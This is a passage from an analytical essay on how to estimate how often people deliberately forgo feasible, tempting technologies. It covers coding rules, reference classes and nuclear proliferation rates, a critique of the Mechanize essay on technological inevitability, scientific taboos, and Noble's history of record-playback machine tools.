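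Public fear played a part, but it does not seem to have been decisive. According to 99% Invisible's *Atom in the Garden of Eden*, amateur gardeners lost interest in the 1960s because they saw few promising results, while the public grew sceptical of all things nuclear as environmental movements developed in the 1960s and 1970s. proto.life's *A short history of atomic gardening* (2021) reports a plant researcher's view that the method makes economic sense for countries with enough farmland and cheap labour, as one would expect if labour was the main obstacle.

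Atomic gardening would not meet a strict definition of a forgone technology, even if fear had been the main obstacle, because people never gave it up. The international database of varieties bred by mutation has more than 3,450 records, according to Zorrilla's *Mutant Variety Database for Climate-Smart Crops Enhanced With New Tools and Features*.

### Whose gain counts as temptation

A technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world but very little to anyone able to build it. Korzekwa's main doubt about the three cases he analysed was that this might be true of them, though they are otherwise among the best documented.

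Geoengineering would cost $1–10 billion a year, far less than the trillions it could save the world. The AI Impacts study also estimates that a large country's net gain would be on the order of $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. A coastal city could build levees for about what geoengineering would cost, or less. The largest oil companies make $10–25 billion a year in profit and might want to protect their market, but they would risk a backlash, so their net gain looks marginal. A coder who uses the global figure will record geoengineering as an almost irresistible temptation, while one who uses the figure for a large country will see something more like a good public investment with serious political risks.

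For nuclear power in the United States, the AI Impacts study estimates that under different regulation it could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so if a fifth of that moved from coal to nuclear, the annual saving would be:

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution, but power companies earn nothing from preventing them. If nuclear replaced natural gas instead, it would prevent about 2,000 deaths and the direct saving would be marginal. Gas generated twice as much American electricity as coal by 2022, so $16 billion probably overstates what the industry could gain now.

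The German figures come from a real government decision. Closing half of the country's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. The reduction in waste and accident risk was worth $0.2 billion. Less than half of the $3.4 billion cost came from producing electricity, and the rest was climate damage spread across the world.

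The gap could be even wider for challenge trials. AI Impacts estimates that the world lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives by not using them during the covid pandemic, but the vaccine makers might not have earned any more by finishing sooner.

Korzekwa also gives reasons to think that the temptation was real. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so a faster method could save them money. Governments have public health among their stated goals and pay for benefits that no company could sell, for example by funding obesity research, so they can be tempted where a company would not be. This reply seems stronger for vaccines than for geoengineering, because a government's own citizens get the vaccine, while most of the benefit of a cooler planet goes to other countries. Britain paid for a challenge trial, which suggests that at least one government was tempted.

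### A coding rule

These problems won't go away, but a written rule at least makes the disagreements visible. For each case, a coder should do the following.

1. Describe the technology narrowly and record the furthest stage it reached. Include the case only if an identifiable person or body that could have continued decided not to.
2. List who held back, and also who could have gone ahead and did.
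3. Record when the restraint began and, if it has ended, when. Require ten years for the main count.
4. Assign the motive to one of four categories: concern (about harm to others or ethics, including a treaty based on either), other (cost, infighting, taste or doubts about feasibility), mixed, or unknown. Prefer documents from the time of the decision to later recollections, and copy out the passage that supports the choice.
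5. Estimate, to the nearest power of ten, how much the best-placed single actor could have expected to gain each year after costs, given what it believed at the time.

"Mixed" is for cases where the evidence shows both kinds of reason but doesn't show that either would have been enough alone. Nuclear-powered aircraft belong there, since Maas cites both risk and cost. "Unknown" is for cases like Westford, until somebody checks the archives. The researcher should publish the count both with and without the mixed cases, and list the unknown cases separately so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for evidence of another motive.

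Two people should code every case independently, from the same documents, and report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. The raw percentage can be misleading when most cases fall into one category. For example, suppose that two coders each put 10 of 40 cases under concern and the other 30 elsewhere, and that they agree on 32 cases, or 80 percent. If each had assigned the same numbers at random, they would have agreed on 62.5 percent on average (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

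kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these coders are slightly less than halfway between the two. With agreement this low, they should rewrite the criteria and code the cases again before anyone uses the total.

### Which way the definition pushes the rate

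Stricter rules about stage, who held back, duration and motive lower the rate of restraint, because fewer cases count while the number of technologies people could have held back from stays the same. In an invented example, 100 technologies are feasible and tempting. People build 80, give up 8 solely out of concern about harm and 4 partly out of that concern, and drop the other 8 for reasons such as infighting. The rate is 20 percent if any motive counts, 12 percent if the motive must include concern about harm, and 8 percent if that concern must be the only motive.

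Which of the three figures to use depends on the question. The 20 percent figure measures how often tempting technologies go unbuilt. The share that people give up because the technology is dangerous is between 8 and 12 percent, since concern may or may not have been decisive in the mixed cases.

A stricter rule about temptation can raise or lower the rate, because it removes technologies that people built as well as ones they gave up. Suppose that only 25 of the 100 technologies were strongly tempting. If people gave up one of those 25 out of concern, the rate is 4 percent, and if they gave up four, it is 16 percent. The lower rate seems more likely, because people presumably find it easier to give up something they don't much want, but this is a guess about how people behave.

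A stricter rule for which technologies count has to apply to both the number forgone and the total. If 25 of 100 technologies were strongly tempting and people gave up one of those, dividing by all 100 gives 1 percent instead of 4. The existing lists make this mistake easy, because AI Impacts and Grace looked for substantial value only in technologies that people had resisted.

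## Choose the technologies to divide by

The denominator is the hardest part of the estimate. It depends on which unbuilt technologies were feasible and on what counts as one technology, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

### Who decides what was feasible

A technology that was built must have been feasible, but we have to judge whether an unbuilt one was, and we can be wrong in either direction. Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and it took until 1991 for anyone to build most of it. According to Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, the engineers of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough. Yet in 1900, the fact that no one had built the machine would have looked like evidence that it was impossible.

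Military weather control may be the opposite case. Maas counts it among the technologies states gave up, and Sandberg treats the 1977 treaty against it as one of the more successful bans. But he describes the cloud seeding in the Vietnam War as limited and unreliable, and nobody has produced a militarily useful version since. If nobody could have made it work, states gave up very little by banning it.

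Doubts about whether a technology would have worked apply only to technologies that people didn't build. Suppose a researcher counts 100 feasible technologies, of which people built 90 and gave up 10, for a rate of 10 percent. If 5 of the 10 would never have worked, the researcher should remove them from both the abandoned technologies and the total, and the rate falls to 5 out of 95, or about 5 percent. If the researcher had instead wrongly dismissed 10 other abandoned technologies as unworkable, the correct rate would be 20 out of 110, or about 18 percent.

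The denominator should also include some technologies that people neither built nor turned down because nobody had thought of them. The hourglass seems to be one. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The hourglass was feasible and useful for most of that time, so it belongs in the denominator for, say, the year 1000, but not in the numerator. Counting only technologies that were built or refused would leave it out.

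Dividing the number of refusals by the number of things people could possibly build doesn't help, because the result is always practically zero. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. With 100 kinds of part and ten positions to fill, there are 100^10 combinations, or a hundred billion billion.

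Sandberg considers this complaint uninteresting because what matters is whether people obtain a capability, not whether they build every machine that could provide it. He is discussing Nick Bostrom's conjecture that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain all "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. Counting capabilities would give a much smaller denominator, but somebody would still have to decide which ones are important.

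### What counts as one technology

Nuclear power could count as one case, one case per country, or one per type of reactor. If we count it once, it was plainly built. If we count by country, the record is mixed, since France embraced it and Austria banned it. If we count by reactor type, there may have been a lot of restraint. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts post on technologies stopped by regulation or taboo, notes that countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. China has an experimental molten salt reactor, but it follows an American experiment of the 1960s, and its small pebble-bed reactor follows a German one that started in 1967. Heninger thinks American regulation held back nuclear research around the world.

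An invented example shows how much the unit matters. Thirty countries could each adopt ten energy technologies. All thirty adopt nine, but fifteen refuse the tenth, which comes in six designs. People built two of those designs and gave up the other four.

| What counts as one case | Cases | Forgone | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A technology, forgone only if every country refuses | 10 | 0 | 0% |
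| A country's decision about a technology | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| A technology, but with the tenth split into its six designs | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| A design, with six designs for every technology and all the others built | 60 | 4 | 7% |

The 27 percent figure is wrong because it comes from counting each variant of the controversial technology separately while counting every other technology only once. This mistake is easy to make because people who study restraint know the cancelled variants of nuclear power in detail but have no reason to learn the variants of technologies such as washing machines.

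One remedy is to use a unit chosen by someone with no stake in the answer. The writer and programmer Étienne Fortier-Dubois had to decide what counts as a separate technology when he built the Historical Tech Tree, an interactive chart of inventions and the links between them. He explains in the magazine Asterisk that a technology with its own Wikipedia page probably deserves its own entry, provided it gives people a new capability and doesn't just adjust an existing design. The rule is crude and depends on what Wikipedia's volunteers find interesting, but a researcher could apply it to both reactors and washing machines.

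### The reference class problem and the possibility principle

Even with an agreed unit, any technology belongs to many classes. Nuclear-powered aircraft were aircraft, nuclear devices, American military projects, and machines that could scatter radioactive material in a crash. People have probably forgone technologies in these four classes at very different rates, and nothing about the aircraft determines which rate is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

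Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every leading interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. He responded by taking conditional probabilities as basic, so that a probability is always relative to some stated condition. On this view, restraint has no single base rate. There is one rate among weapons that governments studied, another among medical techniques that frightened people, and so on. A forecaster still has to decide which to use.

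Political scientists have a rule that narrows the choice. Someone who studies the causes of revolutions also needs negative cases, in which no revolution happened. The United States in 1900 and Canada in 1890 had no revolutions, but Skocpol left both out of her study, and most readers would agree that little can be learned about revolutions from them. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) turned this intuition into a guideline that researchers should select as negative cases only those in which the outcome was possible.

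In a study of restraint, the negative cases are the technologies that people went ahead with. The principle therefore excludes a built technology if there was never any chance that people would forgo it. Nobody had a reason to refuse the ballpoint pen, so we can learn no more about restraint from it than we can learn about revolution from Canada in 1890. By the same reasoning, a refusal should count only if going ahead was possible.

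"Possible" is a matter of degree, however, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. *Appendix F*, a methods note to a study of government intervention, set the cutoff for each causal factor first at the median and then at the average, and either way could dismiss only a negligible number of cases as irrelevant. A higher cutoff risked throwing out cases that mattered. The note objects that such choices are subjective and always open to counterargument, and adds that irrelevant cases do limited harm. They can make a real relationship between cause and outcome look weaker, but if the relationship still shows up, it is probably stronger than it appears.

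That reassurance doesn't apply to a base rate. Including some technologies like the ballpoint pen is acceptable when testing whether protest stops technologies, but it lowers an estimate of how often people deliberately forgo them, because each such case adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

### Every recorded invention

The most obvious class is everything people have invented. The Historical Tech Tree is a convenient list because its rules for inclusion are public. Fortier-Dubois defines a technology as knowledge that people created intentionally for a practical purpose and implemented in physical form, which excludes works of art, games, political events and business models. He counted more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 connections in the tree, and said that many were still missing. Open Culture's *A Visualization of the History of Technology* (2025) put the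 total at 1,889 innovations across three million years.

Dividing Kevin Kelly's 40 or so bans by the larger figure gives a rate of 2.1 percent, and dividing by the smaller one gives 2.6 percent. The rate would have fallen by about a fifth just because one man added entries to the tree. The division is wrong anyway, since Kelly covered a thousand years and the tree covers all of prehistory.

More seriously, the tree leaves out almost everything people decided not to build. By default, Fortier-Dubois dates an invention to its first practical version, so a weapon that was designed but never built would have no date and wouldn't appear on the chart. A researcher would have to add such cases by hand, which would combine a systematic list of successes with an improvised list of refusals. The tree also omits most incremental improvements and has little information on how inventions spread, so it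 can't show that a country did without something its neighbours used.

Even with those cases added, the list would have the ballpoint pen problem on a huge scale.

### Proposals in a programme or budget

A researcher could instead use all the proposals that one organisation considered over a fixed period as the denominator. This is the closest anyone can come to Seymour Fox's position when he recalled what had happened to other textbook teams. Somebody wrote each proposal down before anyone knew whether it would be accepted, so the files include the rejected ones too. The American missile-defence programme would be a natural place to try this, since Maas already names several of its cancelled projects.

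For example, suppose a defence research agency received 300 proposals in ten years and funded 60. It rejected 200 as unworkable, 30 as too expensive and 10 as too dangerous. The agency therefore rejected 3 percent of all 300 proposals as too dangerous, but 10 percent of the 100 it thought would work.

That 10 percent may still be too high. The agency had money for only 60 of the 100 workable projects, so it had to refuse 40 regardless of the risks, and some of the dangerous proposals would have lost on merit. The figure could also be too low, because scientists rarely propose what they know their colleagues would condemn. A strong enough taboo would leave no rejected proposals in the files, so the most complete restraint would go uncounted.

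A researcher working from open records would also miss some technologies because they were kept secret. Since 1952, American law has let the government order an inventor to keep a patent secret if publishing it would harm national security. Sandberg reports that such orders seem to have kept technologies out of public use and reduced follow-on inventions, even after officials lifted the orders.

The main limitation of an agency's budget is that another agency, a company or a rival state may have built what the agency rejected. A budget is still a good source for estimating how often a particular kind of organisation declines a workable idea. People could answer this question with a budget, but it is narrower than the one most of them have in mind.

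### Technologies that looked dangerous

In a post for AI Impacts, Heninger separates frightening technologies from the rest. Governments haven't banned or stifled most technologies, but most aren't frightening, and he finds it hard to imagine how solar panels or ballpoint pens could threaten human survival. Frightening ones, such as weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of medical research, often face bans or heavy regulation, and the bans sometimes work. Nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers, for example, and China arrested the one researcher who genetically modified people. Heninger attributes the successful bans to concerted effort and doesn't claim that bans on frightening technologies succeed by default.

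This is probably the best class for someone who wants to know whether people will hold back from a new technology that scares them. It follows the possibility principle, because fear is one of the main reasons to hold back, and it excludes the pens. But Heninger gives no figures, and "often" and "sometimes" could describe a success rate of 10 percent or 60 percent.

To calculate a refusal rate, a researcher would need to decide how frightening a technology must be to count. Suppose coders rate a set of technologies from 0 to 10 for how dangerous people thought they were. A cutoff of 3 might leave 300 technologies, of which 30 were refused (10 percent), while a cutoff of 7 might leave 80, of which 24 were refused (30 percent). Both rates are correct, but the first covers technologies that were at least mildly frightening and the second covers only severely frightening ones, so anyone who quotes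 either rate should state the cutoff.

Hindsight is a bigger problem than where to set the threshold. People listing feared technologies today will remember biological weapons but may forget aircraft. Before air travel became ordinary, some people wanted global agreements to limit the destructive power of aircraft. If technologies no longer seem dangerous once they spread, while the ones people halted still do, a list made today will overstate how often fear leads to restraint.

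The solution is to choose technologies from warnings written before anyone knew the outcome. A researcher could collect old warnings, such as Bill Joy's 2000 essay, list every technology they mention, and find out what became of each. The list would also include technologies that now seem silly to have feared, which belong in the class as long as they were feasible and people at the time took the danger seriously.

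An international protocol of 1995 prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people. In a statement that Sandberg quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. The 1868 ban covered exploding bullets. We can't tell whether two such bans in 127 years is few, because the number of new weapons that states could have banned in advance is again missing.

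### Pairs of actor and technology

A researcher can also count each actor's decision on each technology as a separate case. In the best-documented example, nuclear weapons, France's decision is one case and Sweden's is another.

Maas gives a range of 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) matches the lower figure, counting 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of nuclear weapons. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that "about three dozen" countries have shown interest, which is close to the upper figure. Maas counts programmes while the other two count countries, so the figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

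Ten countries have acquired nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists the nine that have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The tenth, South Africa, built nuclear weapons and gave them up. The share that stopped short is therefore between (31 − 10) / 31 and (38 − 10) / 38, or 68 to 74 percent. The table shows the results for other denominators.

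| Countries in the denominator | Number | Never built a bomb | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All members of the United Nations | 193 | 183 | 95% |
| Undertook or considered a programme, upper figure | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| Undertook or considered a programme, lower figure | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Launched a programme | 17 | 7 | 41% |

The 95 percent figure is the least useful. Most members of the United Nations could not have built a nuclear weapon, so their not having one isn't restraint, and the possibility principle excludes them from the denominator. The 41 percent figure uses Bleek's count of countries that went beyond exploring and launched a programme, but one published summary of Bleek's paper gives 17 such countries and another gives 16, which would make the share 38 percent.

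The choice between 41 and 68 percent depends on which governments count as having been tempted. A government that asked a few physicists for a report may never have wanted a bomb very much, so including it makes restraint look easier than it is. But a government that launched a programme had already missed its best chance to hold back. Counting only launched programmes leaves out the governments that considered a bomb and decided against it, which are some of the clearest cases of restraint.

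Both figures leave out countries that could have built a bomb but never showed any interest. There may be quite a few of these, since North Korea and Pakistan built one with modest means. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that two dozen countries keep some nuclear latency, meaning part of the capacity to build a weapon, as a hedge. If none of those is among the nine armed states, then 24 of the 33 countries with the bomb or some latency, or 73 percent, have no bomb today. That is close to Maas's range, although the countries are not all the same.

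South Africa counts as a builder above, but it could also count as a case of restraint, since restraint includes giving up a technology after building it. Moving it to that group raises the range to 71–76 percent. Also, not every country that stopped short did so freely. Sandberg observes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions, so some of these governments may have given in to a stronger state without deciding that they were better off unarmed.

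The larger problem with pairs is that they can make restraint look common even where the technology exists and threatens everyone. If about 70 percent of interested countries hold back, that is encouraging for someone who wants to know what the next country will do. For someone who wants nobody to have the weapon, what matters is whether all of them hold back. If ten countries are each 70 percent likely to refrain, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is:

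0.7^10 ≈ 0.028, or about 3 percent

Countries don't decide independently. One country's bomb can push its rival to build its own, and an agreement can persuade several to hold back together. Countries also copy each other's designs. Heninger says that only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. If so, the ten successes are not ten separate pieces of evidence that a determined state can develop them alone. The 3 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how countries can forgo a technology at a high rate even when there is almost no chance that the whole world will.

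### Technologies with an overwhelming advantage

The narrowest option is to count only technologies that promise a quick and enormous advantage and have no good substitute. Barnett and colleagues defend this option in the October 2025 essay mentioned earlier. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They base this partly on how often separate inventors arrive at the same idea, but their claim about restraint depends on how they treat a few historical examples.

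Barnett and colleagues raise two objections themselves, that the United States nearly ended nuclear power and that the world stopped human cloning. They discount nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do about the same job for nearly the same price. They say that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that when a technology's advantages are "quick, overwhelming", efforts to prevent its development will fail.

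Both reasons are sensible. A country with plenty of gas gives up much less by closing its reactors than by giving up electricity. But Barnett and colleagues apply them as tests mainly to the cases that count against their argument. The table applies both tests to all six of their examples. The codings are judgements, and the doubtful ones have a question mark.

| Technology | Quick payoff | Overwhelming advantage | No good substitute | What happened |
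|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ten states built them |
| Industrial machinery | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Smugglers took British designs abroad |
| Printing press | Yes? | No? | Yes | Monarchies failed to control its effects |
| Strong encryption | Yes | No? | Yes? | American restrictions collapsed |
| Nuclear power | No? | No | No | Some countries gave it up |
| Human cloning | No | No? | Yes? | Nobody has developed it |

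Encryption protects secrets, but it doesn't seem to have given any country an overwhelming economic or military advantage. If cloning is excluded from the class, encryption probably should be too, and perhaps the printing press.

The failed restrictions were also attempts to control who else got a technology that already existed, rather than decisions to forgo one. Britain banned the export of machines that its own factories were using. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the press, but they didn't try to do without printing. Heninger argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because once a design exists, other countries can copy it and see what it is good for. If that is right, we can learn little from smuggled looms about whether people could have declined to invent the loom.

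That leaves nuclear weapons as the one clear member of the class, with industrial machinery as a possible second. People built both, so the rate of restraint is zero out of two, which is very weak evidence. Even if people gave up 30 percent of such technologies, two picked at random would both have been built 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). To rule out a restraint rate of 10 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, a researcher would need 29 cases without a refusal. Barnett and colleagues may be right that nobody forgoes such technologies, but their examples can't show it.

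### Whether the narrowing removes every counterexample

Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replied to the Mechanize essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He objects that the essay narrows its claim partway through. At first, technologies "emerge almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right, but later this holds only for technologies with a decisive advantage. He calls the position unfalsifiable because it infers a technology's importance from whether people developed it, so any feasible technology they left undeveloped counts as not decisive.

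Drago's counterexamples are mixed. The most interesting is the wheel in Mesoamerica. People there put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but nobody used carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. If he is right, whole civilisations went without a very useful technology that they understood. But there is no evidence here that anybody considered carts and rejected them, so the example is better evidence against a fixed order of invention than for restraint.

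His discussion of renewable energy bears more directly on the choice of class. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until heavy spending by governments and investors made alternatives competitive on cost. So whether a technology has a good substitute can change, sometimes because people who dislike the technology deliberately create one. Coal would have passed the "no good substitute" test in 1950 but might fail it now. A researcher who applies the test today will exclude from the class technologies that seemed irreplaceable when people decided about them.

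The charge of unfalsifiability is a little too strong. Barnett and colleagues name features that someone could in principle measure in advance, and their claim would be false if the world permanently gave up a technology that clearly had all of them. But they could dismiss an apparent counterexample by saying that the technology had a substitute, paid off too slowly, or offered too small an advantage. They also allow that people may be able to delay a technology, so fifty years of restraint would not count against them. Heninger says most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about that length. On these terms, no case from the past could refute the claim, even though the claim is about what history shows.

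Space-based missile defence illustrates the problem. It was one of only two cases to pass all five filters in the first coding of Maas's list, including the filter for a large gain. Someone who shares Barnett's view could reply that it would never have worked, and that may well be true. But then the class excludes cases for being infeasible as well as for being slow, replaceable or minor, and someone who already knows that a technology was never built can nearly always find a reason to exclude it.

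Maas (2026), in *No True Scotland*, discusses a similar argument about whole societies. People who believe that technology follows a fixed path sometimes dismiss premodern exceptions by saying that those societies were not real technological civilisations. Maas considers five ways of making this distinction and finds them all inadequate. One is to recognise a civilisation by its monuments, roads and armies. This makes the argument circular, because if only societies that developed certain technologies count as civilisations, then all civilisations converged on those technologies by definition.

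Another option is to count only the societies that led towards the industrial revolution. Maas thinks many people implicitly reason this way, but that it doesn't settle much, because historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Which societies and technologies are relevant depends on which explanation is right. For example, choices about mining matter most if the main cause was cheap coal, but the printing press matters most if it was the exchange of ideas among inventors.

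Maas recommends including cases unless there is a good reason to leave them out, and then giving each the weight it deserves. He accepts that we can probably learn more from recent societies similar to our own. His essay is about which societies to count, not which technologies, but he describes the same circularity Drago complains of. A technology's importance can't be part of the definition of the class if the only evidence of its importance is that somebody built it.

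However, ruling cases in also creates a problem for a base rate, because exceptions are the interesting part of any society's history and tend to be included without the ordinary cases. If the count includes the missing Mesoamerican cart, it should also include the Maya calendar, the paved roads, and everything else that people there could have developed and did. Maas does say that cases of convergence should count as well as cases of divergence, but in practice somebody has to list them.

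### The best case for a narrow class

A narrow class can be justified. How much people stand to gain from a technology is surely one of the strongest influences on whether they forgo it. Sandberg reviewed a range of bans of varying success and found that they tend to work when few people want the technology and fail when there are strong incentives to get it. He thinks restrictions on human cloning succeeded simply because demand was very low. If so, a rate that includes cloning will overstate the chance of forgoing a technology that every major power badly wants. Leaving cloning out is the same kind of step as leaving out Canada in 1890.

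A rule fixed in advance would make the narrow class convincing. Coders would use documents written before the decision to estimate the expected advantage, how soon it would come, and the available substitutes. They would do this for both built and unbuilt technologies, ideally without knowing which were which. Hiding the outcome is hard with famous cases, but possible with obscure ones if somebody edits the documents first. Anyone who proposed the rule would also say beforehand what sort of refusal would count against their view.

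The class would still be tiny, so it would help to look at how the rate changes as the advantage grows. In this invented example, the rate falls steadily.

| Advantage people expected at the time | Technologies | Forgone | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Moderate | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Large | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Overwhelming | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The three technologies in the last row prove almost nothing on their own. But the trend in the rows above gives a reason to expect a rate below 5 percent, which would support Barnett and colleagues much better than their own examples do. If the first three rows had all come out at 20 percent, the zero in the last row would look like luck, since at that rate there is about an even chance that none of three technologies would be forgone (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). A researcher who studied only the overwhelming cases could not tell whether the rate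 had fallen across the rows or stayed at 20 percent until the last one.

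## Search for cases that are unrecorded, misremembered or false

After writing down a definition and a reference class, a researcher can reasonably start looking for cases in published lists. These lists leave out refusals that nobody recorded, which makes the count too low, and include some that never happened, which makes it too high. Correcting only one of these errors can therefore make the estimate worse.

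### How cases go missing

A technology can drop out of the record in at least four ways:

- Nobody proposed it, because the subject was taboo.
- Somebody proposed it and quietly dropped it. For example, the Wisconsin company Gisholt developed a control system for machine tools that ordinary machinists could program. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, reports that a competitor bought Gisholt and shelved the system.
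- A firm or a state kept it secret.
- People built it from materials that rotted or burned.

The first two make restraint look rarer than it was, because each lost refusal is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Secrecy can distort the rate in either direction, because governments and companies hide successful projects as well as cancelled ones.

Decay mostly hides things that people built, because a refused technology leaves no remains to decay. The historian Benjamin Breen calls this the "wooden stupa effect". *No True Scotland* illustrates it with the Kushan, who ruled what is now Peshawar in the second century CE and built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall, far higher than almost anything in Rome at the time. Lightning eventually burned the towers down, and nobody today knows exactly what they looked like.

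If a count of ancient technologies misses many that people built, the share they refused will look too high. But societies without writing also left no record of what they refused, so an estimated refusal rate for the ancient world could be badly wrong in either direction. Unless the question is about early societies, it is probably better to start the count in a period with paper archives.

### Subjects that researchers avoid

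Taboos are the hardest of these to study, because people who avoid a subject may not remember avoiding it. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005), in *Science*, originally planned a survey to measure how often scientists run into "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. In ten pilot interviews, they found that few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of research, so a questionnaire would have missed most of what they wanted to count.

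They switched to longer interviews, in which they could explain the questions and probe the answers. In 2002 and 2003 they interviewed 41 academics from highly ranked American departments, including ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine drug and alcohol researchers, and smaller numbers of psychologists and neuroscientists. Nearly half said that formal controls, such as government regulations and university rules, constrained their work. But respondents felt more affected by informal limits, and 42 percent described attempts to censure their own research.

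Some had changed what they studied as a result. Several worked on yeast or mice rather than dogs, partly out of fear of animal rights groups. Drug and alcohol researchers avoided studies that might provoke moral outrage. One respondent mentioned an unspoken rule that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen".

Microbiologists haven't all obeyed this rule, at least not in effect. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a more lethal form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox, while working on a contraceptive vaccine for mice. The new virus killed even some vaccinated mice. If all microbiologists had obeyed the rule, it would be an important case of restraint without a ban or rejected proposal. A researcher who learns of a norm from an interview still has to check whether anyone broke it.

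The 42 percent is not an estimate for science as a whole, because Kempner, Perlis and Merz chose fields that often deal with controversial topics and wanted to learn the range of experiences rather than how common they were. Of the 95 people they approached, 54 did not take part. Researchers with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, and the most frightened less willing. One participant refused to speak until the interviewer proved that she wasn't from an animal rights organisation.

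Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) give a fuller account of the same interviews in *Forbidden Knowledge*. They found that scientists learn what is off limits from "cautionary tales" about colleagues who got into trouble. Respondents cited the expectation of punishment more often than any other constraint. A scientist who drops an idea after hearing such a story leaves no record of the decision, but the colleague's trouble often made the news. A researcher could therefore look for avoided subjects by starting from these controversies and checking whether work on each subject fell afterwards.

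Comparing countries can also help. One respondent said that American researchers rarely ran trials of controlled drinking, in which alcoholics learn to drink in moderation, although researchers in other countries often studied it. The foreign trials show that the research was feasible and that somebody thought it worth doing. This comparison doesn't work for taboos that every country shares, which matter most to someone asking whether the whole world can forgo a technology.

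Taboos can also distort judgements about whether a technology would have worked. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, based on 41 interviews and a survey of 470 professors in 2021, found that professors who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true reported censoring themselves more. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones. Engineers may not behave like psychology professors, but if they do, those who think a forbidden technology is feasible will be the quietest, and a researcher who relies on published opinion may wrongly exclude it as unworkable. This possibility is a reason to ask experts in private.

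Most research that never happens, however, is not forbidden. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) gives that name to research that social movements or other civil society groups think would be broadly useful, but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. In one of its examples, the chemical industry spent a century developing chlorinated products, while critics argued that the same effort could have produced a wider range of chlorine-free alternatives.

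The missing alternatives may be a real loss even if nobody decided against them. Companies could have neglected them just because they already knew how to make money from chlorine. The coding rule proposed earlier requires an identifiable person or body that decided not to continue, so most undone science would not count as restraint.

Some undone science would count as deliberately forgone, because movements also try to prevent research. Frickel and colleagues point out that an activist can see a gap as undone science while funders and established researchers see the same work as dangerous or not worth doing. A researcher should therefore find out who made the decision, and why, before accepting either description.

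### Recovering an abandoned machine

In 1947, engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a system they called "record-playback", which made a machine tool repeat a skilled machinist's work. The machinist cut the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape then produced more parts, accurate to a thousandth of an inch.

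It lost to numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed with US Air Force money and which became the standard way to automate machine tools. A programmer calculated the cutting tool's path from a blueprint and turned it into coded instructions, so nobody had to make the first part by hand.

The historian David Noble set out to learn what had happened to the alternative, but the Air Force had already destroyed vital records. For *Forces of Production* (Noble 2011, first published in 1984), he used patents, trade journals, the project records of the MIT laboratory, and the personal files of John Parsons, the contractor who had sold the idea of numerical control to the Air Force. He also interviewed and wrote to engineers and sales staff who had worked on both systems.

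Some of the best evidence was in unlikely places. General Electric's manual for its tape-controlled machines originally explained how to record a tape at the machine. The company soon deleted that section, although the equipment could still record tapes that way. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, a former General Electric publicist, based the machine in his novel *Player Piano* on the project, and Noble wrote to him about it thirty years later.

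Noble also found out how the published history came to omit the losing side. Albert Thomas, an independent inventor from Virginia, had developed a cheaper and simpler control system in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1968 the trade journal *American Machinist* left him out of its series on the history of automatic machine control. When Thomas wrote in to correct it, an editor replied sympathetically that "our readers don't have to know about that part of it".

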